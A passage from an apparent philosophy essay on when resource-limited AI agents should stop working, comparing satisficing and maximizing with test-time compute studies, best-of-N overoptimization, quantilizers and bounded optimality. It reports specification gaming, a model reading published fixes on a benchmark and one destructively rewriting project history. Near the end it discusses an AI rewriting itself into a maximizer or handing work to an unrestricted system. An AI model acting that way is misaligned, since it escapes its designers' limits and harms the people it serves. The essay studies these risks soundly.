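On this curve, every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. If going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 adds four points, the next four points take another 20,000 tokens and the four after that take 40,000. With natural logarithms, one more token adds about a/x points when the agent has used x tokens, so the agent should stop when a/x equals the shadow price λ, at x = a/λ. If a longer queue doubles λ, the agent should halve the tokens it uses on each request. The formula can hold only over part of the range, since accuracy can't pass 100 percent.

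Newer measurements show that no single curve fits every kind of work. *GIM* (2026) tested models on problems that combine several mental skills, and treated each model at each effort level as a separate test-taker. It reports scores in logits. In the simplest version of this scale, a gain of one logit raises an even chance of answering a question correctly to about 73 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits between low and high effort and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62, which is comparable to the gap between two different frontier models. The average gains varied with the type of problem:

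| Type of problem | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

On spatial problems, most of the gain came from moving from low to medium effort. On logical problems, moving from medium to high helped almost as much as moving from low to medium, and on problems with constraints it helped slightly more. Applying benefit rules to a woman's medical history looks more like logic than spatial intuition, so high effort may be worthwhile for an appeal. But the table shows gains per level, not per token. If the step from medium to high takes many more tokens than the step from low to medium, the gain per token falls faster than these figures suggest. *PetriBench* (2026) found that different models often use very different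 numbers of tokens at levels with similar names. More effort also consistently raised accuracy on its reasoning problems, with diminishing returns.

Long documents can make extra reasoning much more valuable. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models had to find a particular sequence in a long text and reproduce it. All of them did far worse with little or no reasoning, and the amount they needed grew steeply as the search became harder. An agent searching a two-hundred-page medical file may be in a similar position, and at a low effort setting it could miss the one paragraph that would win the woman's appeal.

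Extra reasoning did very little for models that had to look closely at pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave them 85 visual questions that people answer far more accurately. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the xhigh level multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4 to 10.6 percent, or about seven more correct answers. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't improve its accuracy. The models had enough time to think but failed to pick out the right details in the image. If the woman sends a photograph of her refusal letter and the agent misreads the date, thinking more about the deadline probably won't help, but asking her to type the date would take only a few tokens.

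Anthropic gives advice but no figures for its most recent models. It says that most of the gain in Claude Fable 5.2's capability comes by high effort, that gains above that level are uneven, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. This is consistent with diminishing returns, but it doesn't let customers work out an exact stopping point.

### Paying more for the same answer

Sun and colleagues measured what customers would have lost by choosing a lower effort setting. They ran eight models at several settings on four benchmarks: a mathematics contest, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro). They then looked at the tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort couldn't have improved the result.

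The models didn't stop early on these easy tasks. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the agent made nearly twice as many calls to the model. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the highest effort level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Cutting effort too far could also raise costs. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of 21.5 calls to finish tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much. A charity that switches off its agent's reasoning to save money may end up spending more.

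At higher effort, agents also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This is weak evidence that thinking longer makes answers worse, because each agent attempted each task only once per level. When Sun and colleagues ran four attempts per task on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. However, they cite a larger comparison of agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Anthropic also warns that Claude Opus 4.7 can overthink some simpler tasks at the max setting.

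Extra work can do damage. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project while preserving part of its history. At maximum effort, the model checked more, but it also rewrote the history and removed something it had to keep. The lower-effort attempt passed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra compute helps most when a system tries varied approaches and can judge them reliably, and that otherwise it may only produce more redundant or mistaken reasoning.

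Part of the measured benefit of high effort comes from finding existing answers. The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro came with histories that could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75 percent at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3 percent to 59.1 percent. Looking up answers could be useful to a claimant, since an adviser should look up a successful precedent if there is one. But it makes the original score a poor guide to performance on problems without published answers.

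### Starting low and trying again

Neither a high nor a low effort setting suits every task, so it makes sense to choose the level for each one. Sun and colleagues let models choose the level based on a description of the task, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. A simpler method, which they call naïve laddering, worked better. The system tries the lowest effort first, and if the answer fails a check, it tries once more at the highest.

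Suppose a low-effort attempt costs $1 and a high-effort attempt costs $2.50. If a fraction p of the low-effort answers pass, laddering costs 1 + 2.5(1 − p) dollars on average, which is less than $2.50 when p is above 0.4. The true break-even point will usually be higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the expensive ones.

In the experiments, laddering solved at least as many tasks as the highest setting for every model and benchmark. The median saving was 41.5 percent on the science questions and 15.5 percent on the software repairs with the histories removed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83 to 88.6 percent while its cost fell by 17.4 percent, but four of the other models cost more with laddering. The comparison somewhat favors laddering, because a laddering agent that fails gets a second attempt, while an agent fixed at high effort gets only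 one.

Laddering is a satisficing procedure in Simon's sense, since the system accepts the first answer that passes. But it doesn't support satisficing over maximizing, because these benchmarks mark an answer either right or wrong. Once a maths answer is correct, no better answer exists, so accepting the first that passes is also a way to get the best score for the least money. By contrast, an appeal letter that gives the woman a 60 percent chance of success may pass the caseworker's check even though ten more minutes of work would raise her chance to 75 percent.

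The charity would also struggle to check the agent's letters reliably. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but the tribunal may take months to decide an appeal and doesn't give the agent a second attempt at the letter. The caseworker can partly make up for this by returning weak drafts for the agent to redo at higher effort, but her time may be scarcer than the tokens.

### From test scores to claimants

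These studies measure correct answers per token or per dollar, but the stopping rule depends on how much good the answers do for people. A test usually gives one mark for each question, regardless of how much depends on it. The charity can't infer from a five-point gain on a science exam whether high effort would raise a claimant's chance of winning by five points, by one or not at all. Tests also don't normally deduct marks for the harm of a confident mistake, such as telling the man from the hospital to double his dose.

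Sun and colleagues include one cost to people, the time a user spends waiting, which they value at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. In their example with GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80 percent of the total cost at every setting, and including it raised laddering's saving over the xhigh setting from 4.8 percent to 19.5 percent. The wage is a reasonable value for a programmer's waiting time, but it fits the charity's clients badly, because the woman with three weeks until her deadline loses little by waiting an hour, and the man who has to take his tablets tonight may lose a great deal.

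The charity could get better evidence from its own work, for example by having the agent write letters for fifty old claims at both medium and high effort, then asking experienced advisers to compare each pair without knowing which was which. Anthropic similarly advises developers to test several effort levels on their own tasks instead of carrying over a setting from an older model. Even a rough estimate of how much high effort improves a letter would help the charity more than a precise score on a mathematics contest.

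Even with better measurements, we couldn't infer how much help an AI morally owes someone from a commercial limit on its compute. ChatGPT's free plan doesn't include the medium and high thinking levels that paying subscribers can choose, so someone on the free plan may get less computation for a question about an eviction notice than a subscriber gets for a question about a holiday. The difference reflects what each person pays, and it would be strange to conclude from it that less help is good enough for the tenant.

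### A threshold for harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), inspired by Simon, introduces SITAlign, a method that applies a good-enough standard as a model writes. It maximizes one quality of an answer and requires the others only to reach a threshold. In the main experiment, it maximizes helpfulness and requires only sufficient harmlessness.

The case for a threshold came from a small test. Another model scored the harmlessness of answers on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score further would achieve little.

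SITAlign guides a model's output as it is generated, without retraining the model. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one. If the expected harmlessness exceeds the threshold, SITAlign gives harmlessness no weight and chooses the token based on helpfulness and a penalty for straying too far from the model's usual writing. If the expected harmlessness falls short, SITAlign gives it more weight.

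GPT-4 also compared each method's answers with those of an ordinary model. On helpfulness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3 percent better than an earlier method's, which maximized a weighted mixture of the two qualities. The earlier method did better on harmlessness, as expected, because it kept giving up helpfulness for more harmlessness above the threshold. In a second experiment, where humour was the quality that only had to reach a threshold, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10 percent.

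These were small models by current standards. The threshold applies only to the average harmlessness the method expects, so a particular answer can fall below it. Even among answers above the threshold, GPT-4 could still judge almost one in ten harmful, which is far too many for a charity that gives advice about medicines.

SITAlign also doesn't tell an agent when to stop working. It uses extra computation to estimate how each possible answer would turn out, and it maximizes helpfulness within its limits. If both of the woman's appeal letters were harmless enough, the method would favour the more helpful one. A satisficing consequentialist needs a threshold for the overall good an act does, whereas SITAlign has a threshold for one part of that good, harmlessness, and maximizes another, helpfulness.

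### Running out and holding back

When one of OpenAI's models reaches its token cap, the system marks the response "incomplete" and gives the cap as the reason. Anthropic's system returns a similar signal, and the task countdown should prompt the model to report what it has finished before the tokens run out. These signals go to the customer's software, so the woman will learn that her letter is unfinished only if the charity has arranged to tell her.

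An effort setting gives no such warning. A letter written at low effort comes back as a finished response, and neither the caseworker nor the claimant can see what high effort would have added. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the customer can't tell even afterwards how much work was necessary. They are concerned with overcharging, but an agent that did too little would be just as hard to catch.

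The agent should therefore disclose the specific work it left out. If it tells the woman "I have not read the hospital report," she can ask a friend or a law centre to read it before the deadline. The note also lets the caseworker decide whether to use more of the day's tokens on the report.

An agent that sends the weaker of two finished letters hasn't run out of compute. Its response would be marked complete, with no sign that a better letter exists. The controls that developers describe limit how much a model generates or determine which model does the work, so none of them would call for sending the weaker letter once both are written. Adding a note that a stronger letter exists wouldn't excuse the choice, because the woman would ask for that letter and the agent would have used extra tokens on the note.

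## When the best stopping point cannot be calculated

In the search example, the best acceptance level was 80 because each draft used tokens worth 2 and was equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. In practice, the charity's agent would have to estimate both the value of the tokens and the range of the drafts. It could study old appeals to see how much letters vary, and read through the queue to see what its tokens would do for other people. But this also uses tokens, so a maximizer who counts every token has to work out whether the estimate is worth making, which takes still more tokens.

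A satisficer can argue from this difficulty that any agent with a limited budget, even one that set out to maximize, ends up accepting something as good enough. If the agent can never finish working out where to stop, it must at some point stop without having shown that this is the best place to stop.

### Hamlet's problem

Railton noticed the same regress in people who try to decide how long to think. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls it Hamlet's problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, builds up the regress in stages, starting with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At first, her options are just amounts of money. But she could also deliberate before choosing, so we should add the ways of deliberating to her options, then the ways of choosing among those, and so on.

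The regress also appears in the mathematics. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) considers an agent that starts with the utility U(π) of each plan π and subtracts the cost C(π) of evaluating the plan:

U′(π) = U(π) − C(π).

Calculating U′ also takes computation, so the agent should subtract a further term C′(π) to account for it, then another for calculating C′(π), and so on without end. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that deciding when to stop planning is itself a planning problem of the same mathematical type. Russell and Subramanian add that this decision is often harder than the original problem.

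Deciding how long to think about each problem can be hard even for an agent that knows exactly what each hour of thought will achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that plans its delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing time, the company does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units of cost. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan by adding hours one at a time.

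Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can solve every large case. But the problem is easy if each extra token always helps less than the one before. Even when this isn't so, the proof shows only that the problem is hard when the numbers are very large. Dividing two million tokens among a hundred people in blocks of a thousand takes about 200 million simple additions, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The charity's main difficulty is that it doesn't know how much each block would help each person.

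### Pettit's thesis A

Pettit thought it irrational to take the worse option for no reason, but he gave consequentialists a reason to satisfice. His thesis A concerns computational ease, meaning freedom from the work of comparing options. Ease is a by-product that an agent can't secure by calculating for it, because the calculation uses up the effort the agent hoped to save. Someone who keeps checking whether she has fallen asleep has a similar problem. A consequentialist may therefore have reason to adopt a policy of taking the first satisfactory option, without working out each time whether further comparison would be worthwhile.

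Pettit and Brennan (1986) argued in *Restrictive consequentialism* that even if we evaluate options by their probable value, it may often be more rational to select them in some other way.

### The price of a rough level

The good an agent loses by following a rough policy depends on how far its level is from the best one. We can measure this loss in the search example, where each draft again subtracts 2 from the payoff.

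| Acceptance level | Net value | Loss compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 5 |
| 70 | 78.3 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 75 | 5 |
| 99 | −100.5 | 180.5 |

If the agent uses level L, its loss is (L − 80)²/(2(100 − L)). At any level from 73 to 85, it loses at most one unit, which is half the value of the tokens needed to write a draft. An agent that starts at 70 would gain only 1.7 units by finding the best level, 80. If finding it took as many tokens as writing another draft, the agent would do better to stay at 70.

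A rough acceptance level also does well compared with other simple rules. One such rule is to always write a fixed number of drafts and send the best. The best fixed number is six, which gives a net value of 73.7. Any acceptance level from 57 to 90 gives a higher net value.

These figures also make the regress less threatening, because the agent can stop after a step or two without losing much. If it keeps its level of 70, it gives up at most 1.7 units, minus whatever the skipped calculation would have used up. Thinking about whether to calculate can't gain it more than that, and thinking about whether to do that thinking can gain it even less. As Thorstad observes, the effort needed to solve each higher problem grows rapidly while the benefits soon diminish.

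This is a good reason to use a rough threshold, but it is a maximizer's reason, since it weighs the gain from a better threshold against the effort of finding one. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed a more direct role for satisficing, in which the agent escapes the regress by deciding at some stage to stop thinking and accept what is satisfactory. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop thinking at some stage, but doesn't see how satisficing helps. An agent that acts without further thought is not guaranteed to do satisfactorily. A satisficer also has to set an aspiration level, choose the order in which to look at options and decide when to revise her standards, and she could deliberate about each of these for as long as a maximizer could.

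### A level out of reach

The losses in the table stay small only if the agent is roughly right about what it can achieve. Suppose it expects drafts worth up to 100 and accepts only those worth at least 80. If the appeal is the routine one, where every draft is worth between 55 and 65 and the best level is about 59, no draft will pass. After twenty drafts, its best letter is worth about 64.5, but it has used 40 units of compute, so the net value is below 25, compared with about 59 at the best level.

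Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this kind of mistake in simulations. Their agent chooses repeatedly among options whose chances of paying out it doesn't know. It values each option at

ρ × (r − S),

where ρ is the option's share of all the trials so far, r is its average reward and S is the aspiration level. The agent then chooses the option with the highest value.

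Suppose two options have each succeeded half the time, but the agent has used the first for 70 percent of its trials. If the agent's standard S is 0.4, the options' values are 0.07 and 0.03, and the agent stays with the first. If S is 0.8, the values are −0.21 and −0.09, so it switches to the second, which it has tried less. The agent therefore keeps using an option that meets its standard and explores when none does.

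Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options, each with a randomly drawn chance of paying out. They measured regret, the total expected reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. With the level S set at 1, which practically no option could reach, the agent never settled on an option, and its regret grew at a constant rate. An agent that lowered S in response to the results had less regret.

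The agent with a fixed level also did well when S lay between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options. But only the best option meets that standard, so satisficing and maximizing then require the same choice, and a designer would need to know a lot about the options to set S there.

The charity's agent should likewise lower its level if five drafts of a routine appeal all score between 55 and 65. Poor drafts were no reason to lower the level when the agent knew the range, but here it only guessed the range, and the drafts are strong evidence that it guessed wrong. If a draft were equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, the chance of all five scoring between 55 and 65 would be one in 100,000. The agent gets a net value of about 53 if it stops after the fifth draft and sends the best one.

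### Setting the level in advance

An agent's designers can work out its acceptance level before anyone asks for help, so the agent doesn't have to. Russell and Subramanian propose a standard for this called bounded optimality, which applies the maximizer's formula to whole programs instead of acts. If V(l) is the value of running program l on a given machine in a given environment, then l is bounded-optimal if and only if V(l) ≥ V(m) for every program m that the machine can run.

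A program that thinks for too long helps fewer people, which already lowers V, so the formula doesn't subtract a separate penalty for thinking. Spending too long deciding how long to think lowers V in the same way. The standard therefore accounts for every level of deliberation at once, and no regress arises.

The designers' own work also uses resources, but its result can serve many letters. Suppose finding the exact level takes 50 units of compute. An agent that did this for one letter would waste most of them. If the designers do it once and raise the level from 70 to 80, the gain makes up for the 50 units after thirty letters, which is less than a third of the agent's day.

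A best program can exist even if no one finds it. *Defeasible Decisions* avoids the regress by accepting something less than optimal at the highest level, or by questioning whether "optimal" means anything when one can always extend the analysis. An agent with two million tokens a day can't always extend its analysis. Limited compute helps the maximizer here, because the agent's machine has finite memory and can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

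Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if a machine faster by some fixed factor would make up for the program's inefficiency on hard problems. This standard is useful because it is easier to work with. Designers who had two programs that met it would still install the one they knew was better, so a satisficer who likes the idea of a good-enough standard for programs may find little support here.

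In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues apply similar ideas to moral reasoning. An agent is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited computation. They judge an act by whether the people it affects would agree to it in a fair negotiation, which is a version of contractualism. An AI system could simulate that negotiation or follow a familiar rule, and they think it should choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after accounting for the computation it uses.

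Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones. In the hard cases, the system could benefit everyone only by breaking a common rule, such as not opening a colleague's protected file without permission. Models told to follow rules used few tokens but did badly on these cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most tokens. Models told to consider how unusual the case was and how much was at stake before choosing a method kept most of the accuracy and used fewer tokens. The accuracy scores favour negotiation because the researchers used the contractualist solution to define the correct answers. Still, the last prompt shows how a system can take a quick look at a case to decide how hard to think, without starting a regress.

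### Rules that the agent may override

In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks explain when an agent should depart from a rule of this kind. They assume for the sake of argument that act consequentialism is the criterion of rightness, and recommend maxims, or rules of thumb, as the decision procedure. A chess player follows maxims such as "control the center" because she can't calculate every line of play, but she ignores them when she sees a forced checkmate.

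On their account, the agent should reconsider a maxim when the expected gain from doing so is greater than the value of the resources it uses, and should override the maxim if it finds something better. Suppose the advice agent's maxim is to send the first letter that reaches 80. It has a letter worth 82 but hasn't read a short note from the woman's doctor. Rewriting the letter around the note is equally likely to add six points or lose six, and reading the note will show which. By the same calculation as for the hospital report, reading it is worth 3 points on average, so the agent should read it if doing so uses resources worth 2 points. If rewriting could add or lose only two points, reading the note would be worth 1 point on average, less than the resources used, and the agent should send the letter as it is.

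Critics of rule consequentialism call it "rule worship" to follow a rule while knowing that another act would do more good. Agrawal and Danks avoid this charge because their agent follows the maxim only when it doesn't know of a better act and finding out would take too much computation. They also consider the regress that arises because deciding whether to reconsider takes computation too. They answer that people only approximate this decision, and cite evidence that people adapt such decisions to the circumstances, but leave open how.

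*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) extends the idea from maxims to whole moral theories. An agent with a fixed budget has to choose between considering more people and relationships separately (breadth) and following the consequences further ahead (depth). The paper portrays utilitarianism as a broad strategy and contractualism as a deep one that considers fewer people. Virtue ethics requires almost no calculation at the moment of action because the agent relies on dispositions it has already learned.

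In their worked example, a social media platform can sanction only two extremists, or also sanction a user who connects them to moderates. The table shows how the value of each choice depends on how many steps ahead the platform looks. Higher numbers are better.

| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and the connecting user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

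A platform that plans only two steps ahead sanctions all three, because its calculation leaves out the resentment that builds up later. The result is about 0.32 worse than that of the better choice.

Kanwal and colleagues rank strategies by moral regret, which is the value lost compared with an ideal agent that has no limits and chooses the best option. Their paper doesn't argue for any moral theory, and its ranking doesn't support a satisficer who hopes to add her own view to the list of efficient strategies, because it measures every strategy against the best choice. The platform's small budget explains why it sanctioned the third user, but the sanction was still the worse choice.

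### Good procedures and bad results

A satisficer could still try to make the rough level a criterion of rightness by saying that an act is right if it results from a good way of deciding. If the agent's best policy is to write until a draft scores 80, then sending a draft that scores 82 is right, even though the agent could have gone on to write one that scores 95. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection. It is the usual view among theorists of bounded rationality, including Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

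Thorstad objects that this approach makes us judge a decision and the thinking behind it the same way. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting one's first thought about easy sums may be sensible, since checking them all would take too long, but the answer is still wrong. Similarly, if a sensible quick check misses a wrong deadline in the woman's letter, the charity should correct the letter, not defend it as the product of a good procedure.

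Thorstad's alternative is level separation. We compare each act with the other available acts, and each way of deliberating with the alternatives to it, and apply a maximizing standard to both. The time and effort spent thinking count only when we judge the deliberation. His example is a conference-goer who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles and meets her other requirements. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Her method may have been the best way to choose a hotel, but Thorstad thinks she still booked the wrong room.

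This answers the satisficer's original argument. A limited agent must sometimes stop without having shown that it is the best time to stop. But it can stop at the best time without knowing it, and a criterion of rightness doesn't have to be something the agent can check. The regress therefore supports using a threshold as a decision procedure, but not as a criterion of rightness.

The maximizer does have a problem with expected value, however. The level of 80 follows by arithmetic from the range of the drafts and the value lost in producing each one. An agent that knows both figures but lacks the compute for the arithmetic is uncertain about a level that those figures determine. The usual theory of expected value doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that agents know all the mathematics they need. The maximizer must either extend the theory or judge whole programs, as Russell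 and Subramanian do, but neither remedy requires a threshold above which better outcomes stop mattering.

### Letters the agent has not compared

An agent can sometimes be justified in sending the worse of two finished letters, because comparing them would lose more value than it gains. Suppose two copies of the agent have by mistake both written an appeal for the woman. A quick check shows only that both letters are worth at least 80, so as far as the agent can tell, each is equally likely to be worth anything from 80 to 100. A letter picked at random is worth 90 on average, while the better of the two is worth about 93.3. The agent should therefore compare them if doing so loses 2 points of value elsewhere, but not if it loses 4. In the second case, it should send one at random, even though that may well be the worse letter.

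This excuse no longer applies once the agent has compared the letters, because sending the one it ranked first takes no further thought. A defender of satisficing might appeal to thesis A and reply that the agent gets the benefit of its policy only by following it without second thoughts. But the charity could give the agent the rule "send the first letter that reaches 80, unless you already know you have a better one." An agent with this rule needs no more compute to search than one without the last clause, and it sends a better letter whenever it already knows it has one.

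## Reasons for stopping short that do not come from compute

An agent could have reasons to accept less than the best even with unlimited compute. Its estimates may be unreliable, the person it is helping may already have enough, there may be no best option, or moderation may be valuable in itself. If a maximizer who accepted one of these reasons would stop at the same point, the reason only changes what the options are worth or how likely their results are. It doesn't show that an act can be right when a better one is available.

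### The highest score is often too high

The advice agent can estimate a letter's worth only from the score given by a model trained to judge letters, and that score contains errors. Suppose five letters are all worth 60, and the scoring model independently adds or subtracts 10 for each letter with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the five will be 70 in 31 cases out of 32.

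A maximizer can correct for scoring errors. Suppose the true values of draft letters follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring errors have the same spread. On average, half of a high-scoring draft's lead over 50 is luck, so a draft that scores 75 has an expected value of about 62.5. If the errors are twice as spread out for an unusual kind of letter, four-fifths of its lead is luck, and a score of 90 gives an expected value of 58. The maximizer sends the letter that scored 75 because its expected value is higher, though someone who saw only the scores might think she had settled for less.

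Experiments with best-of-N selection, where a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, show how much harm such errors can do. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the accuracy of the selected answers rose to 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. Unreliable training data can have a similar effect. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which results got worse once N exceeded 16. The preference labels in that experiment had 25 percent noise, which is about the rate at which human judges disagree.

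Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network to predict the scoring model's internal response to typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The system then chose the answer with the highest value of

score − λ × prediction error,

where λ here sets the size of the penalty. Accuracy on the mathematics problems now ended at 81.1 percent. The system was still maximizing, but with better estimates.

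Failures of this kind may be uncommon. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 scoring models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. One scoring model did best when choosing between two answers, and its success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Gui and colleagues also showed that if errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on an answer's quality, choosing from more answers never makes the expected result worse. But if very large errors are common enough, then as the number of answers grows, the highest score eventually stops indicating quality, and the selected answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

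Gui and colleagues proved that when choosing from more answers first helps and then harms, the system can stop as soon as one more answer is expected to add nothing. On the six bad combinations, a limit on the number of answers, set using half of the data, raised the success rate on the other half by about nine points compared with always choosing from 32. So the agent may have a reason to stop drafting even when it has no other use for the remaining tokens. A maximizer would stop there too, because it would not expect another draft to help.

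A milder way to select is to choose at random among the N answers while favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) concludes that each N has a best degree of mildness when the scores contain errors, but that the system should take the highest-scoring answer when they don't. This reason for holding back disappears once the scores are reliable, whereas a satisficer thinks the agent may choose less than the best option even when it knows exactly what each option is worth.

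### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer" to limit the damage when nobody knows where the errors are. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a competent person might do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q (Machine Intelligence Research Institute announcement, *New paper*, 2015). A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

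If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. Now let C(a) be any harm that the utility estimate leaves out, where C(a) is never negative. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm obeys

E[C under the quantilizer] ≤ E[C under D]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted source, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

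Suppose the trusted source is a file of 1,000 letters by experienced advisers, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One letter misquotes a medical report, and sending it would do 500 units of harm. The scoring model doesn't detect the mistake and gives this letter the highest score. The other scores are accurate.

| How the agent picks a letter | Average score | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
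|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| At random from the top 10 percent | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| At random from the top 1 percent | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| The highest score | 100 | 500 | −400 |

The last column is roughly 100 − 50q − 0.5/q, which is greatest when q is 0.1. With a smaller q, the agent scores only slightly higher and is much more likely to pick the faulty letter.

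Best-of-N has a similar bound. If the agent draws N letters from the file and sends the highest-scoring one, each letter is at most N times as likely to be sent as with a single draw, so the expected harm is at most N times as large. Limiting the number of drafts can therefore make an agent safer as well as save tokens.

The quantilizer's bound is only as good as the trusted source. *When to use quantilization* gives an intuition for relying on that source: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but she shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. The bound also weakens over a series of choices. If only a particular combination of three letters causes some harm, a 0.1-quantilizer that picks each letter separately could make that combination a thousand times as likely as it is under the trusted source.

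Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, and an agent trained to maximize those points stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Judged by what the designer really wanted, quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players on only one task, in which a simulated robot had to hop forward. On the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

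MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, but it differs from satisficing consequentialism. A satisficer who accepts any letter scoring at least 80 may send the faulty one, which scores 100, because her threshold rules out only low scores. A quantilizer has no fixed level of good enough. It limits how far the agent can depart from what trusted people do, so it would pick a poor letter if all the letters in the file were poor.

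The charity has a reason to quantilize only because it doesn't know which letter contains the misquotation. If it knew, it would remove that letter and send the best of the rest. Carey's stated aim is to choose the strategy that performs best under the worst hidden harm that the human examples leave possible. This is stricter than maximizing expected value, which never gives an agent a positive reason to choose at random. But it is still a maximizing aim, and it doesn't permit the agent to take the worse of two options whose values it knows.

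### Satisficers that become maximizers

A threshold may also fail to prevent hard optimization, because maximizing is one way to reach it. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined an AI system that can rewrite itself and is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If U is the system's utility, then in general

E[U if some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U if some agent satisfices U],

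because a satisficer will sometimes pass up a choice that a maximizer would make. Turning itself into a maximizer may therefore be the easiest way for the system to reach its target.

A reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her target. She can reach her target only by first turning herself into a maximizer, because she would then hold out for the ten and her expected prize would be nine.

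Sally's example depends on her choosing one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine without becoming a maximizer. And if the consolation prize were nine paperclips, she would already meet her target and have no need to change. So a satisficer doesn't always have a reason to become a maximizer, but her standard allows it whenever it gets her to the target.

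Other readers suggested giving the system a utility that stops rising at nine paperclips. Armstrong replied that such a system is already a maximizer, but its utility is bounded. After making nine paperclips, it can still increase the probability that it really has nine, so it may keep counting them over and over.

The charity would face the same difficulty if it told its agent to help at least a hundred people a day and then stop. The agent could meet this target by passing its queue to another system with no limits on what it will do. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer may avoid the problem because trusted people would rarely hand their decisions to such a system, which makes the quantilizer unlikely to do it either.

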